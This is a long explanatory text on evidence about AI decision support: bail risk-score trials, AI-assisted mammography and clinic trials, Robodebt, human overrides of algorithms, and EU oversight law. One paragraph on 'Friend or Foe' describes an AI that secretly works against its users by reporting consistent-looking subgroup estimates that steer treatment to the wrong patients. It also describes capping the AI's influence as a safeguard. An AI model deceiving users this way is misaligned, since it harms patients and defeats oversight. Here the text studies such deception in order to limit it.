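Selective labels make testing difficult as well as training. A court cannot see how people who had to pay bail would have behaved without it, so nobody can calculate a judge's full error rate, with or without a risk score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that researchers can still use a randomised trial to find out whether judges make more or fewer errors when they have the score.

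Suppose a court provides the score in a random half of 2,000 cases, and these are the results:

| | 1,000 cases without the score | 1,000 cases with the score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, then arrested again | 140 | 120 | −20 |
| Released, not arrested again | 560 | 530 | −30 |
| Had to pay cash bail | 300 | 350 | +50 |

With the score, the share of released people who were arrested again fell from 20% to 18.5%. The score prevented 20 wrongful releases, but it also caused 30 needless demands for bail. Chance decided which cases came with a score, so both halves should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. Judges released 30 fewer of these people when they had the score, so they must have demanded bail from 30 more.

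If a wrongful release does 1 unit of harm and a needless demand for bail does ℓ units, then

change in harm = change in wrongful releases − ℓ × change in correct releases

In this example, the score changes total harm by −20 + 30ℓ, where ℓ is how bad a needless demand for bail is relative to a wrongful release. The score therefore reduces harm only if a needless demand for bail is less than two thirds as bad as a wrongful release. We can work this out without knowing how many people in either half had to pay bail needlessly.

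The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. This assumption would fail if judges told defendants their scores. The method also assumes that seeing a score in one case does not change decisions in other cases, which could be false if judges learn from the scores. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this second assumption more plausible.

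They applied the method to the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge at a first hearing chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", which requires no payment. The judge saw the assessment and its recommendation in a randomly chosen set of cases. In the 1,891 cases analysed, an early part of the data, judges' decisions matched the recommendation 75.5% of the time when they saw it and 69.9% when they didn't, but the number of errors did not change significantly. The tool would have looked useful if the county had measured only how often judges agreed with it.

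The trial never let the assessment decide alone, but the data still put upper and lower bounds on how well it would have done. The uncertainty comes from cases in which the judge demanded bail but the assessment recommended release. In the best case for the assessment, all of these people would have behaved well if released, and in the worst case, none would. The randomisation narrows this range, because judges in the other half of the trial released some similar people.

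The assessment recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges without it demanded bail in 25%. Following every recommendation would have led to substantially more needless bail. Counting arrests for any new crime, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that judges alone did better if a needless demand for bail is at least 1.78 times as harmful as a wrongful release. Below that ratio, it is unclear from the data which is better. Llama 3, an open language model given the same information about each person, was also harsher than the judges.

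The full trial led to a similar conclusion. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report that the assessment moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. For example, among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the assessment was available and 58% when it was not. But new criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the assessment and 27% without it. Missed hearings, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

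Griffin and colleagues offer two likely reasons. People with high and low scores behaved more alike than the scores implied, and bail had little effect on misconduct. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave after a signature bond but not after bail. If so, even using perfect predictions to set bail could have prevented misconduct in only about 5% of cases. A trial can therefore find no effect on outcomes because the available action does little, however accurate the predictions are.

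The error count is limited because Ben-Michael and colleagues count a release as wrong if the person later commits a crime, even if bail would not have prevented it. They acknowledge that the right decision may depend on what would happen under both options, but measuring that requires stronger assumptions.

### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence that AI support can improve routine work comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the group without AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that in the AI group, software sent low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and also supported the radiologists' decisions.

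Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do. But finding more cancers does not prove a benefit, because some might never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round (or within two years).

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio of 0.88 has a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the result met that standard. ecancer's *AI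 supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the result as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses, but the data don't establish a reduction.

Screening with AI caught a larger share of all cancers (80.5% compared with 73.8%), with no increase in false alarms. However, a harmless cancer found at screening raises this share as much as a dangerous one. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Still, similar or better detection with much less work is a substantial benefit where radiologists are scarce.

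In MASAI, AI was used both to help radiologists judge images and to decide which images needed two readers, so the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from each. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes two other trials with different baselines. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study where a single radiologist was the norm, AI raised detection by 13.8%. In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist with AI found at least about as many cancers as two radiologists. The review calculates an average across the three trials but advises against using it because the trials addressed different questions.

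### Primary care in Kenya

The first large study of AI Consult covered 39,849 visits to Penda's clinics in early 2025. Researchers randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Physicians who reviewed the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients. This difference could be due to chance. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

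A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, made patient outcomes its main measure. It enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinicians between April and July 2025. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that reviewers again found better diagnoses and treatment plans with the tool, but that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with it and 2.0% without it. The difference was not significant, and hospital admissions and deaths were also similar.

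These results can both be true. Many patients in primary care recover within two weeks even after a wrong diagnosis, so better decisions may have little effect on short-term outcomes. Treatment failure was also too rare to measure the effect precisely. If the two groups were about the same size, a rough calculation puts the true effect between 0.4 percentage points fewer failures and 0.8 points more. The real range is wider because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results.

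Fourteen days may also be too short to detect the most important benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes an infant whose heart made a whooshing sound that a clinician in Nairobi says she would have missed without AI Consult. A specialist confirmed a heart defect, and the child may need surgery. A delay in this diagnosis might not have counted as a treatment failure within two weeks, although we can't tell from one story how often the tool helps.

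Assigning the tool to clinicians instead of individual visits also helped the first study capture the benefit of learning from the tool. The share of visits in which the tool initially raised a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, which suggests that they learned to avoid some mistakes in advance. If each clinician had used the tool for a random half of their patients, this learning would have carried over to the other half and hidden part of the benefit. However, a study of 106 clinicians is less precise than the number of visits suggests, because a few unusually good or bad clinicians can affect the result.

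### Why the trials may have reached different results

| Trial | Setting | How people received help | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Routine screening | AI allocated readers and supported their decisions | Two radiologists without AI |
| AI Consult | Routine clinic visits | AI checked notes and interrupted only for serious concerns | Clinicians using the same records without alerts |
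| ALLIANCE | Case scenarios | Physicians consulted the AI for a diagnosis | Physicians with conventional search tools |

One likely reason is that a model with broad medical knowledge has more to offer Penda's clinicians, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, and treat patients of all ages with every kind of illness. In ALLIANCE, the tool alone was no more accurate than physicians with search tools, so there was little accuracy to gain unless the tool and the physicians got different cases right and the physicians could tell which answer to trust.

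The timing of help may matter too. An earlier version of AI Consult gave advice only when clinicians asked for it. Clinicians used that version in about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct advice. The later version ran automatically after clinicians entered their own notes or decisions. Penda first tried checking each visit only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change.

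In the first month, clinicians with AI Consult left almost as many serious problems unresolved as those who could not see the alerts. Penda then coached clinicians individually, recruited enthusiastic colleagues to promote the tool, and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The benefit increased afterwards. A clinic that installs the same software without these steps may see much less improvement.

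*Augmentation or erosion?* instead distinguishes detecting something specific in an image from open-ended diagnosis. It cites a randomised trial in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, while the GPT-4 trial found no clear benefit. The distinction is useful but doesn't always hold. In *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025), students with a language model diagnosed cases more accurately than both students with conventional resources and the model alone. They also took longer, at 505 seconds per case compared with 287. They may have used the extra time to question the model's suggestions, or they may have had more to learn than the physicians in ALLIANCE.

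These trials differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. A better test would vary one feature at a time, for example by giving some clinicians AI Consult with coaching and others the same tool without coaching.

### A checklist for a claimed benefit

1. What could the people without the model use? They should have had their usual tools and colleagues. A comparison with their own first guess credits the model with any benefit of looking things up.
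2. How well did the model do alone? Without this figure, nobody can tell whether the person added anything.
3. Did the researchers measure outcomes or the quality of decisions? The model's accuracy, agreement with its advice and users' satisfaction are not substitutes. If experts rated the decisions, they should not have known who had help.
4. Did chance determine who received help? If not, more skilled people or easier cases may explain the result.
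5. Are outcomes missing for some decisions? A lower rate of arrests among people released may only mean that judges released fewer people.
6. Could the true effect be zero or harmful? A result that is "not significant" may also hide a worthwhile benefit if the trial was small or the outcome rare.
7. What happened when the model was wrong? An average gain can hide serious harm in those cases.
8. Would the tool work the same way here? Users' skill, training, workload and feedback should resemble those in the trial, and so should the version of the model.

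## How the risks differ from those of automated decisions

If people misuse a model's predictions, one alternative is to let the model decide. This prevents the mistakes people make when using a prediction, but it also removes the person who might have noticed that the prediction was wrong.

| | Decision support | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Source of error | The model, the person, or how the person uses the model | The model, or the rule that turns its output into a decision |
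| Consistency | Similar cases may get different decisions | Identical inputs get the same decision, right or wrong |
| Speed and scale | Staff time limits both | One mistake can affect thousands of cases within days |
| Facts the model lacks | The person can use them, well or badly | Nobody uses them |
| Detecting errors | The person may notice an odd case, or may follow the model anyway | Errors come to light through audits, complaints and appeals |
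| Responsibility | Divided between the person, the employer and the developer | Rests with the organisation and whoever designed the system |
| Appeal | Someone can explain the decision and reconsider it | The organisation has to provide a person with the power to change the result |

Automating a decision removes some of the pitfalls of decision support. Nobody can give a prediction the wrong weight, count the same X-ray shadow twice, dismiss an alert out of fatigue or follow a recommendation for fear of a lawsuit. Nobody can misplace trust in an individual prediction either, but an organisation can still trust the model too much when it decides to automate, and that mistake then affects every case.

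Some risks of decision support remain when the decision is automated. A model that predicts the cost of care instead of illness will miss the same patients whether or not a doctor reads its scores. Feedback loops also remain, and may get stronger because nobody ever overrides the prediction.

Odd cases are more likely to go unnoticed when decisions are automated. Most doctors would hesitate to send home a patient with pneumonia and asthma even if a model rated the risk as low, but an automated system would discharge every patient with that rating. Automation can also spread a single mistake further. Suppose that 100 officials each decide 200 cases a year. If one official misreads a rule, at most 200 decisions will be wrong, but if a programmer builds the same misreading into an automated system, all 20,000 may be. Decision support carries some of this risk too, since all the officials may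 see the same faulty score. Once someone finds the error, though, one correction to the software fixes all future cases.

### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme begun in 2015 to recover overpaid welfare benefits, shows how far an automated error can spread. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* points out that it was not an AI system, and its central error was a simple piece of arithmetic.

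The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme explained how it worked in findings reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Benefits depended on a person's actual income in each fortnight, but the system took the income an employer had reported to the tax office and spread it evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other 13. Averaging gives $1,000 for every fortnight, so the person seems to have hidden $1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. Unless the person could show otherwise, the system recorded a debt and could add a 10% penalty.

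The department had compared tax and benefit records for years, but only to choose about 20,000 files a year for review. An official then checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. From September 2016 the new system sent out 20,000 notices a week. Recipients had to disprove debts up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. In the pilots, only about 40% of people had contacted the department. By late January 2017, 99,404 people (76% of those who had been through the online process) had debts calculated from averaged income.

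The expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, and the department deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off its letters. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission's conclusion that "removing the human element" was "a key factor in the harm it did".

Adding a person would not have been enough, because an official who could only apply the averaging rule would have made the same mistake, though more slowly. In a manual version of the scheme in 2015, staff also relied on the tax data to record debts when people did not respond. The older process had protected people because officials had to look for evidence of what someone had actually earned.

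Members of an administrative tribunal cancelled some debts on appeal because income averaging alone could not prove that a debt existed. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore. In August 2018 outside lawyers gave the government draft advice that the method was not permissible, but the government neither asked for a final version nor acted on the draft.

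The government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income in November 2019. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts totalling $1.751 billion.

Robodebt doesn't show how often automation goes wrong. The Commission found that officials had concealed the scheme's legal problems, and that the proposal to Cabinet had falsely said the way of assessing income would not change. A sealed chapter of its report recommends referring individuals for civil and criminal prosecution. People could still be held responsible for the automated scheme, but doing so took years.

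The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, and that departments explain in plain language how the process works. It also recommended that agencies make their algorithms available to independent experts, and that the government consider creating a body to audit automated decisions. According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, the government accepted the Commission's recommendations, at least in principle. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, argues that the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes of such harm.

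### Staff who corrected faulty scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers test whether people notice when a score is wrong. Call workers at the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 estimating the risk that a child will be the subject of another report or be removed from home. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the software labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

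For a time, the software calculated some scores from incorrect data, such as zeros in place of a family's actual history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen. The study covers 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

Workers used the scores. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool arrived, but their choices moved closer to its predictions. They investigated 71% of the cases that met the threshold for the mandatory label, up from 58% before the tool.

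However, workers did not follow the scores blindly. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of cases in which it was too low, compared with about 30% of other cases in that range. An automated system would have treated all these cases alike. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. More than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in the same range.

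Workers were less successful at sparing families from investigation when their scores were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases the software labelled mandatory, and 57% of those that should not have had the label. Outside the highest range of scores, they showed no clear tendency to discount scores that were too high.

Workers could catch these errors because they had heard the call and could look up the correct records. They had also learned to make such decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether staff hired later would do as well. The tool showed only a score. Displaying the underlying data might have revealed the fault sooner, or it might have discouraged workers from checking the original records.

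The study measures errors against the score the software would have given with correct data, but that score could also be wrong about a child's risk. The study is therefore good evidence that people can protect against faulty data, but weaker evidence that they improve on a model that is working properly.

### Judges who overrode a working algorithm

The bail study by Angelova and colleagues compares judges with an algorithm that was working as intended. It covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of recommendations to detain one, or 18% overall.

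Comparing misconduct rates directly would be unfair, because a judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared that judge's decisions with releasing the 80% who had the lowest risk scores.

Selective labels are a problem here too, but cases were assigned to judges largely by chance, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. The researchers used the pattern across judges to estimate how often defendants below that score would have missed a hearing or been arrested again if all of them had been released.

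Judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override. The results were similar for missed hearings, new crimes and new violent crimes measured separately.

The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm seem to have made better use of facts that it lacked. They overrode it no more often than the other judges did, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, while the other judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The other judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

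A court might want to let only the best judges override the algorithm, but the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably. Teaching judges which additional facts matter may be more practical. The researchers suggest, for example, teaching them to consider whether a defendant can afford bail.

The setting may also have limited what judges could add. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and hearings generally lasted less than five minutes. The hotline workers had more information, including the call itself, and the errors they caught came from bad data. Both results can therefore be true, since people may make a working model's decisions worse and still protect against errors when it fails.

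Letting people override a model is worthwhile only if its failures are common or serious enough. For example, if overrides caused 2 extra mistakes per 100 cases when the model works and prevented 20 per 100 when it is faulty, allowing them would reduce mistakes only if the model were faulty more than about 9% of the time. The case for overrides is weaker if audits can find faults quickly, but stronger if a missed fault could lead to a child's death, since counting mistakes ignores how serious they are.

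### How overlap affects the choice

Amin and colleagues use a mathematical model to study when an organisation should move from letting a person decide alone to giving that person AI assistance, and then to letting the AI decide alone. In the model, the person and the AI each estimate an unknown quantity from a set of equally informative clues, so more clues mean stronger evidence. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how strong each set of clues is but treats the two sets as if they didn't overlap, an error called correlation neglect.

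Let s be the strength of what everyone knows at the start, p the strength of the person's own evidence and a the strength of the AI's. The average squared errors are:

person alone = 1 ÷ (s + p)

AI alone = 1 ÷ (s + a)

assisted person = 1 ÷ T + 2λa ÷ T², where T = s + p + a

The first part of the assisted person's error is the error they would make even if all of the AI's clues were new to them. The second part is the extra error that arises when they already have some of those clues, because the AI then adds less information and they may count the shared clues twice.

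If s and p are both 1, the person's error alone is 0.5. Suppose the overlap is 65%. An AI with a fifth of the person's strength raises the error slightly, to 0.508, so the person is better off without it. An AI with four fifths of the person's strength lowers the error to 0.490, which also beats the AI's own 0.556. But if the AI is 1.2 times as strong as the person, the assisted person's error is 0.465 and the AI's alone is 0.455. The best arrangement therefore changes twice as the AI improves:

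| Overlap | Person alone is best if the AI's strength is | Assisted person is best if it is | AI alone is best if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Never | Below 2.56 times the person's | Above 2.56 times |
| 65% | Below 0.6 times the person's | Between 0.6 and 1.13 times | Above 1.13 times |
| 85% | Below the person's | Never | Above the person's |

Even a weak AI helps if less than half of its evidence repeats what the person knows. If more than half does, a weak AI makes decisions worse, and the person is better off not seeing its advice until it improves. With the strengths used here, assistance is never the best choice when the overlap is above 75%. It is then better for the person to decide alone until the AI becomes the stronger of the two, and for the AI to decide alone after that.

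Overlap, the share of an AI's clues that the human already knows, may stay fairly stable as AI improves. If a doctor already knows 65% of the clues an AI could find, an AI that finds more of them will still have an overlap of about 65%. New kinds of data or a change in what the doctor looks at can change the overlap.

If the AI keeps improving and people do not learn to account for the clues they share with it, the AI alone eventually does best. This is entirely due to the human error, because someone who allowed correctly for the shared clues would always do at least as well with the AI as the AI does alone. Training or displays that reduce double counting would therefore delay the point at which automation becomes the better choice.

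The model is not based on data, and it assumes that people give the AI's evidence full weight, which the radiologists described earlier did not. It also accounts only for accuracy. An organisation might reasonably keep a person involved for the sake of appeals, even if the AI were slightly more accurate.

### Dividing cases between people and AI

An organisation can use different arrangements for different cases. Agarwal and colleagues used the results of their radiology experiment to calculate which cases should go to a radiologist alone, to the AI alone or to a radiologist with the AI's prediction. The AI would read every X-ray first, and its prediction would determine which arrangement was used.

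The calculation compares the harm from mistakes with the cost of radiologists' time. The researchers assumed a radiologist costs $10 per patient and the AI nothing. They estimated from the radiologists' treatment recommendations that a false alarm is about half as bad as a missed abnormality. They then varied the dollar cost of a missed abnormality. The results below are for cloudy areas in the lungs.

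If a missed abnormality costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If the cost is high enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, but in most of these they should not see the AI's prediction. Dividing cases between the AI and radiologists in the way that minimises mistakes is more accurate than sending every patient to an unassisted radiologist, and saves $4.90 per patient.

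Assisted radiologists have such a small role because they rarely did better than both the AI alone and radiologists working without it. When the AI's prediction helped them, the AI usually did even better on its own. When the AI was uncertain and its prediction made their decisions worse, unassisted radiologists did better than the AI. The predictions also did not save assisted radiologists time.

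If radiologists combined the information correctly, they would decide many more cases with AI assistance once a missed abnormality cost more than $100. Even at $10,000, 21% of cases would still go to the AI alone, because a radiologist would add to the cost without changing the decision.

The calculation considers one abnormality at a time. A real X-ray may show several, so a radiologist might have to look at it even if the AI could settle whether one of them is present. Radiologists might also behave differently if they knew they received only the cases the AI found difficult. The AI might be assigned fewer cases if its answers were judged against a standard other than the expert panel's verdict.

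Dividing cases can also limit the harm from a model that nobody fully trusts. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies an AI that may secretly work against its users. Suppose a hospital knows that a treatment helps 40% of patients. The AI divides the patients into two groups, one with 60% of them and the other with 40%. It reports that the treatment would help two thirds of the larger group and nobody in the smaller one. This matches the known average, since two thirds of 60% is 40%. But the treatment could instead help everyone in the smaller group and nobody in the larger one, which would give the same average. A hospital that followed the AI would then treat exactly the wrong patients, and checking the average would not reveal the problem.

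The proposed solution is to limit how many patients the AI can affect. Suppose only 25% of patients need treatment, so the hospital would normally treat nobody. If the AI receives only information that singles out 1% of patients, it can cause unnecessary treatment for at most that 1%. The limit would also cap the harm from an unintentional error, but it caps the benefit from a good model too, so an organisation would want to raise it as evidence of the model's reliability accumulates.

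### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, it must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

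The word "solely" creates a loophole, since an organisation could have an employee approve every result. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made the loophole harder to use in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to meet their payment obligations and sells the scores to lenders. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving their score. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could have said that the lender made the decision, while the lender could have said that a person was involved.

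Under the ruling, a system presented as decision support can legally count as making an automated decision. If a bank's investigator nearly always blocks payments with high fraud scores, calculating the score may count as the decision. The Court did not say exactly how much influence is too much, and a high rate of agreement with the scores does not settle the question.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, which include many used in credit, public benefits and the courts, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of "automation bias", which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. This meaning is closer to overreliance than to the statistical one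 used in the radiology study. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act's original timetable applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties may therefore start later than originally planned, and organisations can check the current dates in the Act as amended.

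Article 14 identifies the right problem, but awareness alone may not solve it. The doctors in Pakistan who followed a chatbot's errors had just completed a course on evaluating AI output critically. Doctors would also need enough time, information and freedom to exercise real discretion.

### Can oversight rules make bad tools seem safe?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to oversee the algorithms as intended. Green argues that the policies can therefore do harm. They give governments a reason to adopt flawed tools, because a person will supposedly catch the mistakes, and they shift blame from the agencies and companies responsible for a tool to the employee who uses it.

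Green concludes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public and its representatives should then be able to review that justification. Green does not conclude that governments should automate more.

The bail study supports Green's doubts, since most judges' overrides made decisions less accurate. The Allegheny County study is the best evidence against them. Call workers did what policymakers hope for from human oversight, and without them the faulty scores would have left more at-risk children without an investigation. The study shows that a general claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too strong. It doesn't refute Green, who asks agencies to test oversight rather than assume that it always fails.

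Robodebt raises a different problem for Green's proposal, because review by institutions can fail too. The department's lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the scheme in 2017 but did not question its legality in the published report. Ministers then cited that report as proof that the scheme was lawful. The official review had made a bad tool seem safe, which is what Green fears human oversight does.

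The risks depend largely on whether reviewers can see the relevant evidence and stop a tool that fails. The Ombudsman had to press for the 2014 legal advice, and then accepted the department's false explanation that it had since changed the scheme to address the lawyers' concerns. A hotline worker in Allegheny County could open a family's records and disregard the score, with a supervisor's approval where necessary.
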